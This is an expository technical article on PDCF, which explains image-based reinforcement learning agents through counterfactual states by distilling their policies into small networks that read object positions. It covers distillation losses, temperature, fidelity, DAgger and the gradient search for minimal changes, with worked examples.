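# Counterfactual explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies through policy distillation

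## What a counterfactual says about an agent's decision

A counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement learning agent describes how the agent's situation would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. For example, a simulated car on a motorway accelerates, but it would have changed lane if the vehicle ahead had been closer. People want these explanations because the agents run on deep neural networks, and people can't read the reasons for an action from a network's thousands or millions of weights. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, proposed a framework called PDCF for finding counterfactuals for agents that act on images. PDCF uses a small copy of the agent because of how such agents choose their actions and because searching for counterfactuals directly in the images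 causes problems.

### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (the information that describes its situation) and takes an action. The environment then passes into a new state and issues a reward, which is just a number. In the highway simulator that Samadi and colleagues use, the agent drives one car among several and has five actions. "Left" and "Right" change lane; "Faster", "Slower" and "Idle" keep the lane and raise, lower or hold the speed. The reward is

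$$R = \frac{u - u_{min}}{u_{max} - u_{min}} - \beta \times collision,$$

where $u$ is the car's speed, $u_{min}$ and $u_{max}$ are its limits, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a crash. The agent earns most by driving fast and hitting nothing.

Training aims at the return, the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, an episode being one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time step $t$ onwards as

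$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} \, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps after that one counts for about a third of its face value. A car trained with $\gamma$ close to 0 would grab any gain in speed on offer, even if it led to a crash a few seconds later.

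A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. Samadi and colleagues explain agents trained with three algorithms. A DQN (deep Q-network) agent estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the return it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. An A2C (advantage actor-critic) agent gives each action a probability and chooses by those probabilities, while a second part of the network, the critic, guides training by estimating how good the current state is. A PPO (proximal policy optimisation) agent also chooses by probabilities, but its training keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one. For the purpose of explanation, the three agents are much alike because each takes images as input and outputs one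 number per action.

A single image shows where the cars are but not how fast they are moving. The agents therefore receive a frame stack of the last four images and can detect motion from the differences between them. Each image in the driving tasks measures 128 by 64 pixels, so the network takes in 32,768 numbers each time it chooses an action.

### A changed state that changes the action

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations the form that most later work uses. In their example, a bank's automated system refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, a model gave a certain output because certain variables had certain values, and it would have given a different output if those values had been different and everything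 else the same. Many different changes to the input would usually change the output. The ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, and Wachter and colleagues call it the "closest possible world", a term from philosophy.

An agent's input is a state. Suppose the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. A counterfactual state $s'$ is a state close to $s$ in which the same policy picks a different action $a'$. If the person asking names $a'$ in advance, it is called the target action, and the counterfactual state depends on which action they name. Samadi and colleagues show this for a highway scene in which an A2C agent picks "Faster". To make the agent pick "Left", their method moves the car in front closer and gives it a sideways velocity to the right. To make it pick "Right", the method blocks the way with cars ahead and in the left lane. Both changes make sense as driving,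 and Samadi and colleagues take them, along with two more for "Idle" and "Slower", as a sign that the agent's policy is rational. One scene is weak evidence for that, but it does show what sort of information a counterfactual state provides.

A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts outside the model. This information is modest, because Wachter and colleagues deliberately don't try to convey the model's internal logic, as most explanation methods do. They take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. If a person would stop believing $p$ once $q$ were false, then $q$ explains the belief, whether or not the belief is sensible. Their example is somebody who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual state describes the agent in the same way. If the agent changes lane for a foolish reason, a good counterfactual reveals that reason, which is what an engineer looking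 for faults would want.

A counterfactual also describes only part of what a decision depends on. If it changes a feature, and that change was needed to alter the decision, then the decision depends on that feature, but the decision may also depend on features the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students. This does not show that the network's predictions for white students were independent of race. Similarly, a counterfactual that moves only the car in front does not show that a driving agent's decision was independent of the car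 on its left. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals for one decision, which helps, though no finite number of them can prove that a feature was irrelevant.

The loan applicant can act on the explanation by earning more or contesting the decision. A passenger cannot rearrange the traffic, so the explanation instead helps the passenger or the engineer understand the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic also argue that researchers cannot simply carry the definition over from classifiers, because an agent acts in sequence and has goals and plans. The same small change in state might make two agents leave their lane, one to avoid a collision and the other to overtake, and a counterfactual state would not distinguish between them.

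### Changing the action or the policy instead

"What if it had braked?" is also a counterfactual question about the car, and perhaps a more natural one in ordinary speech. It keeps the state the same and changes the action. To answer it, we run the simulator forward from the alternative action and compare the outcome with what the agent actually achieved. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a system of language models to answer such questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A user can ask why the agent did not take a particular action at a given time, and the system can hold that action over a stretch of time. The user can also ask for a vaguer change, such as more conservative behaviour, which the system translates into a smoother series of actions, or have the whole policy replaced, for instance by a simple controller that only switches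 between two settings.

Other researchers have worked on whole sequences of actions. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes methods that look for alternative paths differing from the original by at most a fixed number of actions. All of these approaches can show a user whether another course would have gone better or worse, but they do not identify what in the scene made the agent accelerate.

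The policy itself can change too, by as little as possible. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what least change to an agent's policy would raise or lower its performance to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, starts from a trained policy $\pi_0$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$|J_\pi - R_{target}| + k \cdot D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi).$$

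Here $J_\pi$ is the average return of the new policy and $R_{target}$ is the return the user asked for. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and $k$ sets how much that distance matters. The algorithm runs the current version of the policy for a batch of episodes and averages its return. If the average is close enough to the target, the algorithm stops; otherwise it adjusts the policy's weights slightly and repeats the process.

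In practice, the distance term can keep the policy so close to the original that it never reaches the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore measure distance from the latest version of the policy instead, updating this reference point after a fixed number of updates. This lets the search reach its target, but many small changes can add up to a large one, so the result may not be the smallest change that would have worked. The result is also a second neural network. Users can learn something by watching the two policies play side by side, as Deshmukh and colleagues do in five standard test environments, but the new network's individual decisions are as opaque as the original's.

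PDCF and its direct competitors change only the state. The agent's weights stay fixed, so the new action results from the new state. "Counterfactual" has this sense from here on.

### Why not search the pixels directly?

Searching directly for the smallest change to the agent's images that produces the target action tends to find a change that users can't see. The search can adjust 32,768 numbers, so it can shift each one by an amount too slight to notice, and the combined effect of these shifts inside the network changes the action. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Researchers mostly study adversarial examples as a weakness, because an attacker can use them to fool an image classifier.

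Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that this is more than a family resemblance. Given a network $f$ and an input $x$ with output $y$, both searches look for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs and $y'$ is the output that the searcher wants. Formally it is one problem. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, went on to work out conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and upper limits on how far apart their solutions can lie. Yet "you would have got the loan with £45,000" is an explanation, and a dusting of invisible noise is not. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) puts the oddity plainly: the noise satisfies the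 definition of a counterfactual and is still mostly meaningless.

Wachter and colleagues concede that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they distinguish it from a counterfactual explanation in two ways. First, they argue that the literature on attacks measures distance badly, favouring tiny changes to many variables over a clear change to a few. Second, they argue that the doctored images lie just outside the space of real images and so do not show a possible world.

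Browne and Swift accept neither. Against the first, they cite attacks that alter a single pixel, a change that is as sparse as possible and visible to a person but explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world. In their view, the difference is whether the changed numbers mean something to people, as an applicant's income does and the redness of one pixel does not. The things a person would care about in a picture are spread across thousands of pixels. They use driving as an example, saying that an explanation of a driving instruction in terms of pixel values would be a non sequitur.

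Their case against distance measures seems right, but they dismiss possible worlds too quickly, at least for simulators. A simulator draws its images from a list of objects, so "possible" has a definite meaning. An image is possible if some arrangement of objects would produce it, which rules out invisible noise. Both sides then recommend much the same approach for a simulated car, which is to change meaningful quantities, such as the positions of other cars, and let the simulator draw the result.

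The frame stack makes a pixel search even harder because it quadruples the size of the input and requires the four images to be consistent with one another. Suppose the gap to the car in front measures 30, 29, 28 and 27 metres in the four images. If a search changes only the last gap, to 12 metres, the car jumps 16 metres between two images. The agent may well change its action, but perhaps because of the absurd closing speed rather than the short gap. Shortening the gap by 15 metres in all four images would preserve the motion. Samadi and colleagues say the positions across the stack should also look like a realistic manoeuvre and respect both speed limits and the shape of the road. A search that changes pixels one by one enforces none of these conditions. Image generators trained to produce whole frames avoid the invisible noise but can still place a car on the verge.

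### Where PDCF stands among methods of explanation

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the agent they need. Black-box methods only feed the agent inputs and record its outputs. Other methods also need the weights; Samadi and colleagues call a model opened up in this way a "grey box". The distinction matters for counterfactuals because the quickest searches follow gradients, which measure how changing each input number would affect the output, and calculating them requires the weights. PDCF follows gradients through its own small copy of the agent and only queries the original. Calling it a black-box method still slightly understates the access it needs, because it makes the copy using the agent's scores or probabilities for all the actions, not just the chosen action.

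Methods also differ in when they provide the explanation. Some policies are interpretable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules that the agent learns instead of a network. Post-hoc methods explain an agent that has already been trained. They include counterfactual states and surrogates, which are simpler models used in place of the original.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Counterfactual states explain single actions, and Saulières finds only five papers on them, plus six on counterfactual sequences. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the decision, appear in 32 papers. Surrogates, which explain whole policies, appear in 34, half of which use decision trees. In August 2026,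 *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still described counterfactual methods for agents as few and confined to simplified environments like Gridworld and Atari games. PDCF's highways and roundabouts are slightly more realistic, but the cars are coloured boxes seen from above.

PDCF does not fit neatly into Saulières's scheme, since it builds a surrogate of the whole policy to explain single actions. It is therefore open to an old complaint, repeated by Browne and Swift, that if a surrogate captures the network's decisions well enough to explain them, there is no reason to use the network. The complaint has some force for decision trees that take the same input as the network. But PDCF's surrogate needs a list of every car's position, which a simulator can supply but a camera cannot, so it could not simply replace an agent that works from images.

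The procedure has four steps. Samadi and colleagues first train the teacher, the image-reading agent whose decisions they want to explain. They then distil its policy into a much smaller network, the student, which receives a list of the objects in the scene with their positions and, in driving, their velocities. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's action scores or probabilities for the same moment. Third, they search for the smallest change to the object list that makes the student pick the target action. In the driving tasks, the student takes in 24 numbers, each describing a car, while the teacher takes in 32,768, so the search has little room for invisible noise. Finally, they convert the changed object list back into a stack of images and give it to the teacher. The counterfactual counts as valid only if the teacher switches to the same new action as the student.

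## Distilling an image-based policy into a small network that reads object positions

Policy distillation began as a way to make agents smaller. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) took DQN agents that had learned to play Atari games from the screen and used them as teachers, training new student networks to imitate them. The idea came from work on classifiers, where a small network learns from a large network's outputs. Those outputs are useful for training because they score every option, not just the best one. Students with about 7% of their teachers' parameters (adjustable numbers) scored as well as the teachers on average over ten games. Rusu and colleagues also distilled ten agents into a single larger network, which reached 89% of the ten teachers' scores.

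Those students received the same images as their teachers. PDCF instead gives the student a list of objects, which makes the student useful for explanation. Imitation is also harder in one respect, because the list may leave out something the teacher used.

### Pairing object lists with the teacher's scores

The student learns from recorded play and never receives a reward. In the Atari work, the DQN teacher played with its weights fixed and took 5% of its actions at random so the games varied. A memory held the latest ten hours of play, storing the recent images and the teacher's Q-value for every action at each step. After each new hour of play, the training program updated the student's weights 10,000 times. Each student needed 500 hours of play, less than half what its teacher had needed.

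Samadi and colleagues write their own dataset as

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(\sigma_i, v_i^T)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the object list at time step $i$, $v_i^T$ is the teacher's output for the images at the same step, and $N$ is the number of pairs. In driving, that output is five Q-values for a DQN agent, and five numbers that determine the action probabilities for a PPO or A2C agent. The simulator provides both the images and the list, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

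The pairing works well only if the list contains everything the teacher's decision depended on. For driving, the list includes velocities, which the teacher has to work out from its four images. For Pong, Samadi and colleagues list only the positions of the paddles and the ball as the student's inputs, with no velocities. The first version of their paper gives 16 inputs and 12 outputs "for 4 environments", which would be four positions and three actions per game. If so, the student can't tell which way the ball is moving.

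Suppose the teacher moves its paddle up with probability 0.9 when the ball is rising and 0.1 when it is falling. If the ball passes through a certain position equally often in both directions, the student receives the same four numbers each time. The best it can do is output the average, 0.5. In general, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities does best with

$$\pi_S(a \mid \sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_T(a \mid s) \mid \sigma\right],$$

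the teacher's average probability for action $a$ over all the image stacks $s$ that share the object list $\sigma$. More training doesn't help, and neither does a bigger student. The same would happen if a Pong agent had learned to react to the score display at the top of the screen, since the score isn't on the list.

### Three ways to measure the imitation

Each training update adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. Samadi and colleagues compare the three losses that Rusu and colleagues tried.

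Mean squared error compares the raw outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| v_i^T - v_i^S \right\|_2^2,$$

where $v_i^S$ is the student's output for the object list $\sigma_i$. A low value means that the student's scores are close to the teacher's, but the student may still choose differently. Take a state with three actions to which a DQN teacher gives the Q-values 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98. The teacher picks the second action. A student that outputs 1.01, 1.00 and 0.98 has a squared error of only 0.0005 and picks the first. Another student outputs 2.00, 2.02 and 1.98, so its error is 3, six thousand times as large, and yet it ranks all three actions correctly.

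Near-ties like this are common in Atari games because an agent acts about 15 times a second and a single action rarely changes the return much. Rusu and colleagues found that training reduced the squared error, but the students still played worse than those trained with the other losses.

Negative log-likelihood ignores the scores and keeps only the teacher's favourite action $a_{i,best}^T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\left(a_i^S = a_{i,best}^T \mid \sigma_i\right).$$

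The loss is lower when the student gives a higher probability to the action with the teacher's highest Q-value. This suits the purpose better, since the student is supposed to choose as the teacher does. But the loss is the same whether that action's Q-value exceeds the next highest by 0.02 or by 20. If training left some noise in the teacher's Q-values, the noise decides many of the near-ties, and the student learns to copy those choices with full confidence.

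The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j} p_{i,j} \ln \frac{p_{i,j}}{q_{i,j}}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(v_i^T / \tau\right), \quad q_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(v_i^S\right).$$

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly these probabilities reflect the teacher's preferences. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's temperature-adjusted ones, and is largest when the teacher gives an action a high probability and the student gives it a low one.

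Rusu and colleagues tested the losses on four games, with students the same size as their teachers. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Game | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q\*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

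KL divergence came first in every game, but only Breakout and Q\*bert show large differences.

### What the temperature does

With a temperature of $\tau = 1$, the softmax of the three earlier Q-values, 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98, is about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. A student that learned these targets almost perfectly could still pick the wrong action because of an error of one percentage point. PDCF uses $\tau = 0.01$ for its DQN agents. Dividing by 0.01 turns the Q-values into 100, 102 and 98, and the softmax becomes about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02, which makes the second action the clear target.

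If the values of two actions differ by only 0.001, the same temperature still gives them probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, so the loss penalises the student little for choosing either. Negative log-likelihood would train it to choose the slightly better one.

In classification, researchers usually raise the temperature above 1 because a trained classifier tends to give one class nearly all the probability. Softening the probabilities shows which wrong classes it scored highest. Q-values are often almost equal, so their differences need sharpening instead. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) describes temperatures below 1 as the usual choice in policy distillation. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), which distils agents that control mobile-phone networks, uses the same loss and also recommends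 low values.

The formula divides the teacher's outputs by the temperature but not the student's. The loss is therefore smallest when

$$v^S = \frac{v^T}{\tau} + c,$$

where $c$ is any constant, since adding the same number to every output leaves the softmax unchanged. In the example, the gap between the first two actions is 0.02 in the teacher and 2 in a perfect student. The student's outputs rank the actions in the same order, but they are no longer Q-values, and nobody should read them as predictions of the return.

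Rusu and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.01 after trying 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on four Atari games. The best value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the Q-values, which has the same effect on the softmax as halving the temperature. So a temperature that works well for Atari may not suit motorway driving, though Samadi and colleagues use 0.01 for both.

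For PPO and A2C agents, $\tau$ is 0.7, a milder adjustment, because these agents' outputs already encode probabilities. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. The most probable action stays the same, but a student that matched these targets perfectly would give it a slightly higher probability than the teacher does.

### How much smaller the student is

The teacher in the driving tasks has three convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the images to detect local patterns. They reduce the images to 3,072 numbers, which feed a layer of 512 units and then one output for each of the five actions. The student passes its object list through two layers of 256 units each to five outputs, with no convolutional layers.

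Samadi and colleagues report 88,686,246 parameters for the teacher and 72,453 for the student, a difference they describe as three orders of magnitude. But the layers they list for the teacher add up to about 1.6 million parameters, nearly all of them in the connections between the 3,072 numbers and the 512 units. By that count, the teacher is about 22 times as large as the student, not 1,200 times.

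The printed total exactly matches the standard image network in Stable-baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning programs, if the input images are 448 by 448 pixels. This network has three layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. Rusu and colleagues' teachers have the same layers, with 1,693,362 parameters for 84 by 84 pixel images. On 448 by 448 images, the third layer of filters produces 173,056 numbers, and connecting these to the 512 units takes about 88.6 million parameters. The filters, five action outputs and one output that estimates the value of the state bring the total to 88,686,246. The match suggests that the count came from a PPO or A2C network built for much larger images than the 128 by 64 pixel images described in the paper.

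The student's printed total of 72,453 parameters is also slightly off. With the 24 inputs listed in the paper's table, the student would have 73,477. The printed total requires 20 inputs, which could be two position and two velocity values for each of five cars.

None of this undermines the method, which depends on the student having meaningful inputs, not on its exact size.

### What the students earn

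Samadi and colleagues judge the distillation by comparing each student's return with its teacher's. In the final version of their table, most students in the driving tasks keep over 90% of their teacher's return. The choice of loss matters most in Pong, where the student of the DQN agent reaches 109% of its teacher's return with KL divergence and only 29% with squared error. Rusu and colleagues' student, also trained with squared error, kept 94% in the same game. It had the same architecture as its teacher and saw the same images, while the PDCF student is smaller and reads object positions, so several differences could explain the lower result.

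The results changed considerably between the first version, which Samadi and colleagues posted in May 2023, and the third, which they posted in October. In the first version, the six driving students achieved between 70% and 91% of their teachers' returns, averaged over ten trials of 30 episodes. The row for Pong repeated the numbers for the roundabout, including a teacher's score of 235.5, even though the maximum score in Pong is 21. The later table is clearly the better one to use, but differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

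Some loss of return would be normal for students of PPO agents. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports scores for Atari students with 25% and 7% of their PPO teacher's parameters. The teacher reached 169% of a DQN agent's score, while the larger student reached 150% (about 89% of the teacher's score) and the smaller one 141% (about 83%). Rusu and colleagues' students of DQN agents had matched or beaten their teachers at those sizes.

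### Why equal returns do not mean equal decisions

According to Samadi and colleagues, similar scores for teacher and student show that the distillation has worked. Similar scores would be enough if the student were going to replace the teacher, but PDCF uses the student to find where the teacher's decision would change, so the student has to make the same decisions as the teacher in the same states.

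The driving reward depends only on speed and collisions. Once a car has reached its top speed, "Faster" and "Idle" do the same thing, so a student could swap them throughout an episode and still match the teacher's return. But a counterfactual generated from the student could then be wrong about what would make the teacher switch from "Faster" to "Idle", because the student switches between the two actions in different situations. Two policies may also overtake on opposite sides and arrive equally fast.

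In Q\*bert, the student scored 155% of its teacher's score. Apart from luck, a perfect copy would score the same as its teacher, so this student must also be making different choices. Rusu and colleagues welcome such results as a sign that distillation refines a policy, but a student that chooses differently is less useful for explaining its teacher.

Conversely, a student may agree with its teacher on 99% of steps and still earn much less reward. If the disagreements occur at random, about 95% of 300-step episodes contain at least one, and a single wrong lane change can end an episode in a crash.

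Fidelity measures the agreement directly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compute it as

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max_j v^T_{i,j} = \arg\max_j v^S_{i,j}\right\},$$

which is the share of $n$ test cases in which teacher and student have the same favourite. In PDCF, the teacher would receive the images and the student the object list from the same moment. The measurement would be cheap, since the simulator provides both anyway. Samadi and colleagues do not report it for ordinary states. They compare the two networks' choices only on the counterfactual states, when they check these on the teacher.

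A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a teacher picks "Faster" 80% of the time, a student that always picks "Faster" has a fidelity of 80%. Two good drivers will also agree often just because both brake for the same obstacles. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues suggest training another student in the same way from a different teacher and measuring how often it agrees with the first teacher. In their experiments on image classifiers, these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did. A driving student could easily have a high fidelity without having learned anything specific to its teacher.

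### Which states the student learns from

Fidelity also depends on the states used to measure it. If the teacher always keeps a safe distance, its recorded play contains almost no states with a car directly in front of the bumper. A student trained on this play has little basis for choosing an action when its own mistake leads to such a state.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called DAgger. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out its steps. In round $t$, a mixture of the two policies acts:

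$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1 - \beta_t)\,\hat{\pi}_t,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the current student and $\beta_t$ is the teacher's share. The algorithm records the states that this mixture visits and asks the teacher what it would do in each of them. It adds the answers to those from all earlier rounds and trains the next student on the whole collection. The student's own mistakes thus supply the states it most needs to learn about. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program, and it did better than earlier approaches.

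In policy distillation, either the teacher or the student can play while the program collects data. This is the main difference between the two procedures that *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) prints side by side. Rusu and colleagues let the teacher play throughout and noted that their students still did well. Samadi and colleagues describe a single fixed dataset and no rounds in which the student acts.

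*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared training on moves chosen by the teacher, by the student or at random, using 1,000 randomly generated 20-by-20 grid worlds. When the student chose the moves, it needed on average a third as many steps to recover the teacher's full return as when the teacher chose them. It also matched the teacher better, both on the states the student visited and across the whole grid. Random moves eventually gave the best match across the whole grid, but took about ten times as many steps as letting the student choose. Letting the teacher choose gave better agreement than letting the student choose only on the states the teacher visits, which Czarnecki and colleagues call an artificial case that rarely matters in practice.

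For PDCF, it matters which states the student is trained on. People want the teacher's decisions explained, so every search starts from a state the teacher visited. The search then moves the cars around and may end in a state that neither network would ever reach by driving, such as one with vehicles blocking every lane. A student made for explanation should therefore agree with its teacher on both the teacher's states and altered versions of them. Neither network's own driving covers the altered states well. A simulator could produce them by shifting cars at random in recorded scenes and recording the teacher's action in each, although 24 inputs allow far too many combinations to cover them all. The grid-world experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues support this argument only loosely, because their policies were simple tables with an entry for each square, and they leave deep networks to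 future work.

Their analysis also shows that a student's policy may oscillate forever if training mixes imitation with rewards from the environment and the teacher can distinguish states that look the same to the student. PDCF avoids this problem by training through imitation alone.

Recent work uses both the teacher's data and the student's own. *Spectral Distillation* (2026) trains students on two million steps of a teacher's play and none of their own, and judges them by the reward they earn. In work on language models, learning from the student's own output is usually called on-policy distillation. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) defines it as training in which the student produces the text and the teacher grades each next word. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) blends the two models' probabilities at every word, much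 as DAgger's formula does, and notes that this differs from choosing one model to write the whole text.

### How closely a student can match

Stanton and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether enough data and training make a student a perfect copy of its teacher. The students came close on handwritten digits, agreeing with their teacher, a small network, on more than 99% of test images. On a harder set of photographs in 100 categories, the best of many training recipes reached only 86% agreement with a teacher made up of five networks.

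Students with exactly the same architecture as their teacher also fell short, even though the teacher's own weights would have given a perfect match, so lack of capacity was not the reason. Adding 50,000 artificial images improved agreement on new images a little, but it stayed below 80%. The students also failed to fully match their teachers on the images they had trained on. Agreement there fell to 95% with the extra images, and to as low as 60% when Stanton and colleagues heavily altered the training images.

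They conclude that students match their teachers poorly mainly because training gets stuck. In one experiment with a smaller network, training a student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised its agreement with the teacher on the training images only from 79% to 83%. They then started students with weights partway between random values and the teacher's weights. Students that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still matched it poorly, but those that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. PDCF can't start its student this way because its two networks have different shapes.

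*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) re-examined the question on smaller datasets. Students that agreed more with their teachers gained more accuracy from distillation, though none agreed completely. Stanton and colleagues had not found this link between agreement and accuracy when the student was the same size as its teacher.

It is unclear how much of this applies to PDCF. A driving agent chooses among five actions rather than 100 categories, and a short object list is an easier input than a photograph, so the student may match its teacher more as the digit classifiers did than as the photograph classifiers did. But the student has far fewer parameters than its teacher and a different kind of input. Given the classifier results, it is unsafe to assume a close match, and a good return doesn't establish one. If student and teacher agreed on only 86% of states, about one search in seven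 would start from a state where the student already disagrees with the decision it is supposed to explain.

### Where the object list comes from

PDCF needs a simulator to provide its object lists, because a camera supplies only images. Samadi and colleagues call this the main limitation to address, and suggest training networks to translate between images and lists. They point to work on disentangled representations, in which researchers train networks so that each internal number tracks a single property of an image, such as one object's position.

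An object detector would be a more common solution, but its mistakes would carry over to the student. If the detector misses a car half hidden behind a lorry and the teacher brakes for it, the dataset pairs "Slower" with a list of objects that shows a clear road ahead. From enough such pairs, the student learns that the agent sometimes brakes on a clear road, and an engineer reading the counterfactuals might blame the agent instead of the detector. The final test on the teacher also requires translating object positions back into images.

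The same group's later paper, *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), trains a network to generate the changed images directly, guided by saliency maps. This method needs neither a student network nor a simulator that lists its objects, but it does need the agent's weights to compute the maps.

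## Searching for the smallest change that alters the student's action

Searching for a counterfactual is similar to training a network, except that the search adjusts the input data and keeps the weights fixed. In PDCF, this data is the object list of a single scene. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimisation program that can train a network can also run this search, and Samadi and colleagues adopted their method with few changes.

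### Two costs and the weight between them

Let $\sigma$ be the original object list, $\tilde\sigma$ a changed version of it, $M^S(\tilde\sigma)$ the student's output for the changed version and $\tilde a$ the target. The search looks for the $\tilde\sigma$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CF} = \lambda\left(M^S(\tilde\sigma) - \tilde a\right)^2 + \|\tilde\sigma - \sigma\|_2.$$

The squared gap penalizes missing the target. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, penalizes altering the scene. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much alteration to accept to close the gap.

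If $\lambda$ is too small, the search fails even if it finds the scene with the lowest loss. The unchanged scene has zero distance, so its loss is $\lambda$ times the squared starting gap. Any scene whose distance from the original exceeds that amount has a higher loss than the unchanged scene, even if it is the nearest scene in which the student switches action.

### The search step by step

1. Start from a list of random values. Wachter and colleagues start every run this way. Starting exactly at the original list would cause a small technical problem, because the Euclidean distance has no gradient there, just as a cone has no slope at its tip.
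2. Feed the list through the student and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers.
4. Move every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the size of the step for each number.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling. If the output is still too far from the target, raise $\lambda$ and continue.

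The gradient in step 3 is

$$2\lambda\left(M^S(\tilde\sigma) - \tilde a\right)\nabla M^S(\tilde\sigma) + \frac{\tilde\sigma - \sigma}{\|\tilde\sigma - \sigma\|_2}.$$

The second part always has length 1, so the pull back towards the original scene is equally strong for small and large changes. The pull towards the target weakens as the gap closes, and the search stops where the two pulls balance.

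A neural network's loss can have several such stopping points, called local minima, and some are much better than others. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss.

### An example with two features

Suppose the student has a single score, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and the target is 3 points above the current score. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have length 1. A step of length $r$ in their direction raises the score by $r$, and a step of the same length in any other direction raises it by less. The best change therefore lies along the weights, and the loss becomes

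$$\lambda(3 - r)^2 + r, \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \qquad r^* = \max\left(0,\; 3 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose also that the student's action flips once the score has risen by 2.2.

| $\lambda$ | Best step | Remaining gap | Does the action flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | No |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.99 | 2.495 | 0.505 | Yes |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the pull towards the target starts at $2 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, which is weaker than the opposing pull of 1, so the best choice is to change nothing. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the search changes the scene but stops 0.2 short of the point where the student's action would change. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the action changes, but the search goes 0.295 further than it needs to.

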